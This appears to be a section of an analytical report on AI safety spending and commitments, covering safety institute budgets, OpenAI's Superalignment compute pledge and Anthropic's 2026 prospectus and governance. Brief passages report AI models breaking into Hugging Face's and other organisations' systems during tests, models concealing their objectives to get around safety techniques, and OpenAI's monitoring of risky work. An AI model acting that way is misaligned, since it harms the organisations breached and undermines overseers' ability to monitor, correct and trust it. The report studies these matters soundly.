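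Governments that spend money on national AI may still depend on other countries. According to a think-tank index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. Even the two leaders, the United States and China, rely on foreign suppliers, such as Taiwan's chip factories.

The main alternative is to download an open-weight model and run it on domestic chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A country can therefore get a capable model for free, though it will be less capable than the best ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping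 copies of such models and buying enough chips to run them, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

This option could disappear if China stopped releasing its best models or the United States restricted their use, so governments have a reason to retain some ability to train models, even if they can't match the frontier. A year-old model can translate documents or sort security alerts, but it may be a poor defence against an attacker with a newer one. Governments that want independence can thus settle for much less than governments that want military superiority. A small country that announces it will compete at the frontier has probably underestimated the cost or has another reason for the announcement.

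### Public spending on AI safety

Governments spend far less on testing whether AI is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, began in 2023 with £100 million and later had a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its 2024 budget, Canada gave its own safety institute C$50 million over five years.

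The Canadian figure gives the clearest comparison because it was part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. About 2 percent of the package was for safety, and most of the rest was for computing power. In the United States, the center's $10 million was about 0.3 percent of federal spending on AI research in 2024. The center is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, which had $47.1 million for its core AI research in 2025. Even if all of that counted as safety spending, it would be only 1.1 percent of federal spending on AI research.

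These ratios show that governments have kept safety testing small and specialised while investing far more in computing. They are poor evidence of how much governments care about safety, partly because testing a model takes far less hardware than building one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost British testers about £65. At that rate, a hundred attempts would cost £6,500, while a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Modest budgets can also pay for fast work, since the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. But the assessment was preliminary and covered only cyberattacks, and its overall score was based on a single set of 41 tasks.

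Governments also fund some safety work under other budget labels. The American research budget includes money for AI security and evaluation methods but does not list it separately. Europe's gigafactories must offer tools for checking whether AI systems comply with the law, and the cost of those tools will count as infrastructure spending.

Regulation can also achieve a lot with little public money, because companies pay most of the cost of complying. The June order against Anthropic cost the US government almost nothing, yet it took two of the world's most advanced models out of use. Reports linked the order to someone finding a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. It applied only to foreigners, which suggests that officials were more concerned with national security than with safety in general. The order restricted frontier AI more than any safety institute had, but it would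 not show up in a comparison of budgets.

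## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute for safety research

Governments publish at least part of what they spend on AI safety, but developers rarely do. Epoch AI's breakdowns of developers' costs, for example, do not separate safety research from other research. OpenAI's 2023 promise to give safety research a share of its compute is therefore one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what a developer said about safety with how it used its resources.

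### The pledge and the team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). They explained in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods rely on people to judge a model's behavior and would fail once models were much smarter than the people judging them. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, run it on "vast amounts of compute", and solve the main technical problems within four years.

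OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but it was easy to misread as a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever use. The South China Morning Post wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be read to include compute secured after the promise.

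In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. GPT-4 trained on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above the model that supervised it.

The Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources, about six people familiar with the team's work, said that its budget never came close to the promised 20 percent and that managers routinely refused its requests for more.

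The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said that the shortage worsened after this, while another said that it had existed from the start. If it did worsen then, losing Sutskever may be part of the reason, since he was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. A shortage from the start would be stronger evidence that OpenAI had never given the pledge much priority, because the company would have been failing to deliver even while the pledge's most powerful supporter sat on its board.

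Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

### OpenAI's later account

In July 2024 five US senators (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. They left out the words "secured to date", so they were asking about a much larger promise than OpenAI had made.

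Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He said OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, but he did not say how much compute safety research had received so far. Altman then posted that OpenAI would give at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company", NDTV reported. He too did not mention that the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023.

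The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI offered the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligence, and said the new team's work would add to existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. Under Kwon's description, OpenAI could count that existing work towards the 20 percent and might meet much of the target without doing anything new.

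### How much compute 20 percent could mean

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, and used 100 in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. This growth is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute bill has tripled each year. The total over four years is 4,000 units.

| Meaning of the pledge | Units for safety | Share of four years' compute |
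|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 100 units, once | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 80 | 2% |
| 20 percent of everything under contract in July 2023, if contracts for future delivery brought that to 1,000 units | 200 | 5% |
| 20 percent of all compute as it grows | 800 | 20% |

The largest version of the pledge is 40 times the smallest. The senators asked about the version in the last row, which the original wording does not support. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. It could have been 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

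The share of OpenAI's compute that went to safety research would have depended heavily on timing. If OpenAI had delivered the 20 units evenly over four years, safety research would have received 5 percent of its compute in the first year but only 0.2 percent in the last. If it had waited until the fourth year, it could have delivered all 20 units with 0.7 percent of that year's compute.

Kahn's reporting is better evidence that OpenAI kept the team short of compute than that it broke the literal promise. His sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but if OpenAI had spread that 20 percent evenly over four years, the team would have been due only a quarter of it in the first year. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the smallest version of the pledge.

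A late schedule for the compute would even have suited the team's plan to build an automated researcher first and then run it at large scale. But a company following that plan would probably have told the team's leaders about the schedule and would have had little reason to close the team after ten months.

### What the pledge signalled

OpenAI gave a percentage, a starting date and a deadline, which is more than most companies offer in safety pledges. But it named no auditor, published no yearly targets and set no penalty for falling short. OpenAI could put off delivering the compute and might never deliver it, so making the pledge was weak evidence of its intentions on safety. Delivering the compute early, when chips were scarce and product teams would have had to give them up, would have been much stronger evidence.

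OpenAI also stood to gain from the promise, because it was recruiting machine learning researchers in the same announcement, and a large supply of compute attracts people who need it for experiments. A developer that never meant to keep such a promise would have had the same reason to make it.

The researchers who had been promised the compute were the main people who could hold OpenAI to its word, since they knew how much they had received and could resign in public. OpenAI's exit agreements made this harder. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticize the company or lose shares they had already earned, and that OpenAI could also take back the shares if they broke the promise. After Vox revealed these terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

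Kahn's sources would not give their names, partly because they feared losing their shares. The silence of other former employees is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied, and public criticism deserves more weight because the critics were risking money.

### The resignations as evidence

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argues that Sutskever and Leike gave up professional opportunities as well by leaving. He writes that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about dangerous AI, with the best models to study and immense resources. They could also have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. Salib concludes that they would have left only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety research.

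But Leike and Sutskever gave up less by leaving than Salib assumed. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic to work on the same problems, and in June Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. A researcher with options like these might leave over a fairly modest disagreement.

Sutskever's resignation is particularly hard to interpret because he had tried to remove the chief executive and failed, which would be reason enough to leave almost any company. In his farewell post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike had no publicly known conflict of that kind, and he gave a specific reason for leaving, which Kahn's sources largely confirmed.

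Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, probably took the largest financial risk. When he refused to sign the exit agreement, he expected to lose shares that he estimated made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. Someone leaving only for a better job would have had no reason to take that risk.

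Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers who left in the months around the two leaders' resignations. It is hard to judge whether that is high without knowing the normal rate of departure. If OpenAI had 60 safety researchers and 15 percent left in an ordinary year, four or five would leave every six months. The departures were also not independent, because people who work together hear the same complaints and may follow one another out.

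The dispute has several other possible explanations. Research leaders nearly always want more compute, and OpenAI may have been refusing requests from every team because chips were scarce. Managers may have doubted that a team of about 25 could make good use of such a large share. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described a difference over methods. They wanted to learn about safety mainly by testing models under development, and to rely less on theories about future ones.

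Salib rejects some innocent explanations as implausible, such as OpenAI having solved the problem or having learned that its systems would never be dangerous. He concludes that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or the people who left were delusional. This leaves out the possibility that OpenAI's managers still worried about AI risk but gave long-term research a low priority whenever it competed with products for chips. Leike's and Kokotajlo's departures fit that explanation well. They are good evidence of the company's priorities in early 2024, but they do not show that its earlier concern was fake, and they are weak evidence of its priorities in 2026.

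### What outsiders can measure in 2026

Outsiders now have more figures about safety work at developers, but none of them gives the share of compute that goes to safety research.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. If it covered everything OpenAI did, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17 percent. If it covered a tenth of the work, monitoring would use about 2 percent. This 20 percent is unrelated to the 20 percent OpenAI promised for safety research in 2023, and is used to run safeguards.

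OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring, so it is bearing the cost itself. But it introduced the monitoring after models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models, and even a developer that cared only about revenue would want to prevent another break-in.

Headcount is easier to understand than compute, but it is becoming less informative as AI agents do more of the work. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so a team of 25 was about 3 percent of the staff. By September 2026 the company was reporting 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, so people supplied only about a quarter of the workdays. A developer could give most of its agents to product work without changing the number of safety researchers.

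A count of safety papers would also be misleading, because developers have a commercial reason to keep secret the methods that make models more capable, and less reason to hide safety research. Safety could therefore make up half of a developer's publications but only a small part of its work.

Grants to outside researchers are more reliable because both sides know the amount, but they are small. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research led by the UK AI Security Institute. That is about 0.02 percent of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

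The largest sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", practical ways to protect society from AI's risks. It gave no schedule and did not say how it would divide the money. OpenAI projects that it will spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure over five years. If half of the foundation's commitment went to AI resilience over the same period, that half would equal about 1.5 percent of the projected spending.

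The Foundation's pledge is weak evidence of how far OpenAI would slow down or give up revenue for safety. The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so its ability to pay depends on the company's commercial success. When it sells shares to fund a grant, the company's chips and product plans stay the same. The grants could still do a lot of good, especially if they support research that no developer has a commercial reason to pay for.

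### Safety work that also sells the product

Even a developer that wanted to publish an honest figure would have to decide what counts as safety research. Leike helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI listed this method among its alignment techniques in 2023. Salib notes that the method also gets credit for making language models useful as chatbots, so the same research helped both safety and sales.

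Much other safety work also helps the developer's business. A company won't pay for an agent that ignores instructions or deletes its files, so research on reliability attracts customers. Filters that stop a model from helping criminals also protect the developer from lawsuits.

Suppose a developer uses 4 percent of its compute on safety research with no commercial value and another 10 percent on work that makes models both safer and easier to sell. It could defensibly report either 4 or 14 percent as its spending on safety. A measure of how much the developer is doing to reduce harm should include at least part of the 10 percent, whatever the motive.

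To judge motive, it is better to compare against a developer that cares only about revenue. If that developer would also have spent the 10 percent, only the remaining 4 percent is evidence of safety-relevant intent. Outsiders can't observe what a purely commercial developer would have done, but they can look for spending that is hard to explain commercially, such as research on systems that don't exist yet. The Superalignment team did this kind of research, so its closure is stronger evidence of OpenAI's motives than cuts to a reliability team would have been.

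### Disclosures that would help

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every use of their chips, sort the uses into categories and publish each category's share of compute every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In their invented example, 64 percent of compute goes to research on capabilities, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to safeguards against misuse, while the rest serves customers or sits idle.

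Under the proposed rule, any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so reinforcement learning from human feedback would not count as safety work. This makes it harder for a developer to pass off product work as safety research, but it also understates how much useful safety work gets done. Each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research so that readers could check how they were classified.

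Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify that developers were slowing down, and it would be less precise about safety. They estimate that good auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if developers tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed the 4 percent that goes to other research in their example.

Developers may also object that such figures would reveal their plans to rivals. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think companies can track researcher headcount and the division of compute fairly easily. They suggest that governments collect the compute figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but industry totals would not show whether a particular company had kept its promise.

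In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, including METR, evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An assessor with similar access to a developer's records of chip use could check whether the developer had kept a compute pledge.

A better pledge in 2023 might have committed OpenAI to use at least 5 percent of its compute each quarter for safety research that met a published definition, with an auditor reporting the result. That amount would have grown with OpenAI's total compute, and the Superalignment team's leaders could have pointed to a missed target within months. Including the figure in financial filings, as Dean and Larsen recommend, would also have created a legal penalty for reporting it falsely.

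## Anthropic's stock prospectus: business commitments and safety claims in one document

OpenAI could leave its safety pledge vague because nobody could easily sue it for falling short. A company that sells shares to the public has less room to be vague, since investors can sue over what it tells them. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The public share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute, and warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

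### How liability changes what a company writes

A prospectus describes a company's business, finances, owners and risks to people who might buy its shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the modern form to the railway manias, whose investors had little warning of what could go wrong. Under US law, people who buy shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or omits one that readers needed to avoid being misled, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The law also restricts what a company can say outside the prospectus. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft, it gave no price or number of shares and cited the SEC rule that governs such notices.

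False statements of fact in a prospectus are therefore expensive, but opinions carry less legal risk. Anthropic predicts transformative AI, writing that it believes AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialization had. In a 2015 case involving the company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it hid facts that undercut it. Anthropic's prediction is therefore somewhat better evidence of what its leaders believe than the same words in a speech would be, but it is no better as evidence of how AI will affect the economy.

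Liability works differently for risks. A company that leaves out a risk may face a lawsuit if the harm occurs, while a company that lists one only has to add a paragraph. Suppose an omission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion judgment. The expected cost is $10 million, far more than a lawyer charges to write a paragraph. A long list of risks therefore shows what a company could imagine being sued over, but not how likely it considers each risk.

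### Revenue, costs and cash

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | not available | 5.6 | 9.9 |

The figures for January to March are the half-year results in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, minus those for the second quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarter-to-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

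Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the business was still profitable before the donation charges and the cost of paying staff in shares.

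Some headlines reported a much larger loss. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money with notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as an expense even though it hadn't spent that money.

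Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from the public offering and a private sale to seven companies. Five of those seven sell it chips or computing capacity. Of the $26 billion they paid, $12.5 billion was financing that Google and AMD had already promised, so the private sale brought in less new support than its size suggests.

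### Why the totals for compute differ

The October filing left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank, so reporters assembled their own totals from the items it did list.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | October filing | Leases for compute and infrastructure |
| At least $475 billion | October filing | Purchases from cloud companies |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune | The $417 billion, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of later capacity |
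| Up to $750 billion | Fortune | The $475 billion, plus chip leases and probably the same estimate |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November amendment | Purchases and leases together |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November amendment | The same, updated |

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe it as future leases, which is more plausible because Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts during 2026. The $475 billion is from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which equals the sum of the October figures for Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceX ($120.5 billion).

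Adding the leases to the cloud purchases gives $892 billion, within 1 percent of the total that Anthropic published a week later. Google's contract grew by $6.8 billion in between, which explains some of the difference. The two October figures were probably the two parts of Anthropic's total. If so, each of Fortune's totals left out much of the commitments.

Anthropic's official total of $895.4 billion in commitments includes $213.8 billion for arrangements that it can terminate or that depend on unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Without these, the total is about $682 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that fix no dollar amount, which would raise the full total to as much as $1,070 billion. Sean attributes an extra $125 billion to $150 billion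 to Google chips for 2028 to 2031. That is probably part of the $150 billion to $175 billion, so adding both would count it twice.

### What the commitments imply about expected growth

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, some of it under take-or-pay contracts, which are among the most expensive commitments to abandon.

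Anthropic can cover the first year of its compute commitments from cash, but paying for later years depends on growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. After the first year, that leaves $381 billion over 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. At the same ratio, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter rate.

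Three more quarters of 47 percent growth would be enough. Anthropic's managers must therefore expect a very large business. Like OpenAI's managers, they don't necessarily expect a transformed economy, since $200 billion is about 0.6 percent of American GDP.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times in ten. If that policy still holds, Anthropic's central forecast must be much higher than the revenue its contracts require. The $5.0 billion of short-notice compute fits this account, since a company that plans for slow growth will have to rent extra capacity if growth is fast. But Amodei said this at a conference, before Anthropic signed most of the contracts. In the prospectus, the company acknowledges that it must increase revenue rapidly to pay for them and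 that it expects its growth rate to decline.

The contracts also make any promise by Anthropic to slow down more expensive to keep than it would have been before 2026. If Anthropic halted all use of its models for three months in a year when $70.7 billion was due, it would owe roughly $18 billion for idle capacity. A halt to training alone would cost less, because Anthropic could use some of the chips to serve customers.

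### The warnings about AI

The risk section is 69,800 words long, about 30 percent of the filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares it with Meta's, which has 15,600 words. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400, so much of the length probably comes from legal custom rather than unusual fear.

The content is more distinctive, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to give investors such extreme warnings. SpaceX also develops AI and went public in June, so a warning about extinction is evidently not standard in AI companies' filings. Anthropic had a particular reason to include one because its staff had discussed the subject so openly. In September one of its researchers quit with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*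 (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle it.

Anthropic's prospectus words the risk to humanity cautiously, saying that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers did not take appropriate precautions. The full passage, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), attributes the worry to researchers, regulators and others but does not say whether Anthropic's leaders share it. The company's CEO, Dario Amodei, has been much more direct elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

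Anthropic discloses that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with bad aims could therefore undermine the work meant to detect those aims. Models have also become better at getting around safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests.

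In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic says this follows from its internal estimates, so a false claim would be easier to challenge in court than a general statement of concern. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research soon, but weaker evidence that it is alarmed, since investors would also welcome faster research.

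### Understatement, advertising or legal cover

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He observes that in the filing Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. In his view, the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also reads the filing as describing a business that depends on AI improving AI and will lose to its rivals without it.

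The prospectus doesn't fit well with a more cynical interpretation, that talk of extinction is advertising meant to make the product sound powerful enough to be worth buying. A company advertising danger would put it near the front and describe it vividly. Anthropic instead opened with cures for diseases and faster economic growth, and used its flattest language for extinction. The theory might still explain some of its executives' speeches.

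Protection against lawsuits explains the wording better, since it would account for the long list, the vague attribution and the use of "could" instead of "will". But Mowshowitz's reading could still be right, because lawyers may have toned down a fear the founders really hold. Amodei's public estimate suggests that they did.

An invented example shows how weak the general warning can be as evidence that Anthropic's leaders seriously fear extinction. Suppose an observer puts the probability that they do at 50 percent. The observer also assumes they would include the warning with probability 0.95 if they have this fear, and 0.7 if they don't but have the same record of public statements. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the warning raises the observer's probability from 50 to 58 percent.

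Mowshowitz's other claim, about willingness to bear costs, is harder to test. If Anthropic planned to give up a large part of its revenue for safety, it would have a strong legal reason to warn investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. That sentence would protect Anthropic if it later gave up revenue for safety, but it doesn't commit the company to doing so.

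Anthropic is more definite about slowing down. Amodei has publicly backed "pacing the frontier", an effort to slow AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but treats the rest of the effort as something the whole industry must do together. A company interested only in revenue would take that position, but so would one that feared AI and expected less careful rivals to overtake it if it slowed down alone.

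Chakravorti makes a different complaint, that Anthropic's prospectus counts harms only as possible costs to the company. It mentions excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention workers losing their skills. This is a fair criticism of prospectuses as a source of public information, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't care about other people, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors about their own risks.

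### Who controls the company

| Shares | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Class A | The public, founders and others | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
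| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost no vote |

Classes T, F and E give their holders no share of the profits. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its board. The trustees choose their own successors. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four made a career in AI safety.

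Anthropic's trust has limited power over the founders. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the board's seven seats by itself. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A trust that could overrule the founders would be stronger evidence that they care about more than profit, because founders who cared only about profit would have little reason to accept it.

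loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the company charter that applied before the offering. Any such mechanism had to be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. Under that charter, the chief executive could also break a tied vote of the board. One of the trust's seats was vacant in early October, so the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three if Amodei had sided with them.

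The founders' 50.1 percent is even weaker evidence about safety, because founders of all kinds like to keep control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The founders' 50.1 percent lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, which would leave the trust much stronger.

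Founder control does make it possible to sacrifice profit, because public shareholders could not stop the founders from withholding a profitable model. Shareholders also could not force them to withhold a dangerous one. Investors apparently did not mind. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed a few days earlier, so the structure can't have cost it much money. The trust would be much better evidence if its directors ever blocked a profitable decision on safety grounds and prevailed.

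### The founders' pledges

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. At $83 a share, each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion. Each would give away $15.9 billion and keep $4 billion. The seven pledges total about $112 billion.

Very few people who cared only about personal wealth would give up that much, so the pledges are good evidence of other motives if the founders honor them, but they may never transfer the shares. Anthropic has already moved about 5 percent of the company, worth $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which dilutes every shareholder's stake.

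However, generous founders may still be unwilling to slow down. A founder who plans to give $16 billion to charity can give $32 billion if the share price doubles, and so still has a reason to want more revenue. Lichtenberg also calculates that the Class F share would preserve the founders' say over the company even if they gave away 98 percent of their shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The pledges make it less likely that the founders are motivated by money, but no less likely that they want to build the most powerful AI themselves.

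### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not offer it to the public until March 2023. In its essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explained that it chose to use the model for safety research first, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems was smaller.

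CSET's *Decoding Intentions* interpreted the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to release products. It contrasted this with the release of ChatGPT, which appeared to push rivals into hurrying out their own products. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman reprimanded her because he thought the paper harmed the company while federal regulators were investigating it. Toner later said that he had misled other directors to try to get her removed. In November 2023 she joined Sutskever in voting to fire Altman. The quarrel over the paper was one of several causes, and the broader reason Toner and her colleagues gave publicly was that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board.

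With hindsight, the delay was extremely expensive, because ChatGPT gained about 100 million users within two months and became the best-known AI product. But what the delay shows about Anthropic's intentions depends on how much Anthropic expected it to cost. Few people in mid-2022 foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, and even OpenAI was surprised. Anthropic was a year-old research company with little experience with consumer products and limited compute to serve one. It might have waited for ordinary commercial reasons, such as fear that an unreliable chatbot would damage its reputation.

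Anthropic did not publicize its decision to delay at the time, so a desire for publicity is a poor explanation for it. But this also means outsiders learned the reason from Anthropic itself, later, when a reputation for restraint had become useful for recruiting researchers. The delay is moderate evidence of safety-relevant intent in 2022 and weak evidence of the company's intent now, because it owes $70.7 billion for a year of compute and would lose far more by waiting than it would have then.

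### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In the more recent dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic knew much more about what it stood to lose. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because those terms would have allowed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

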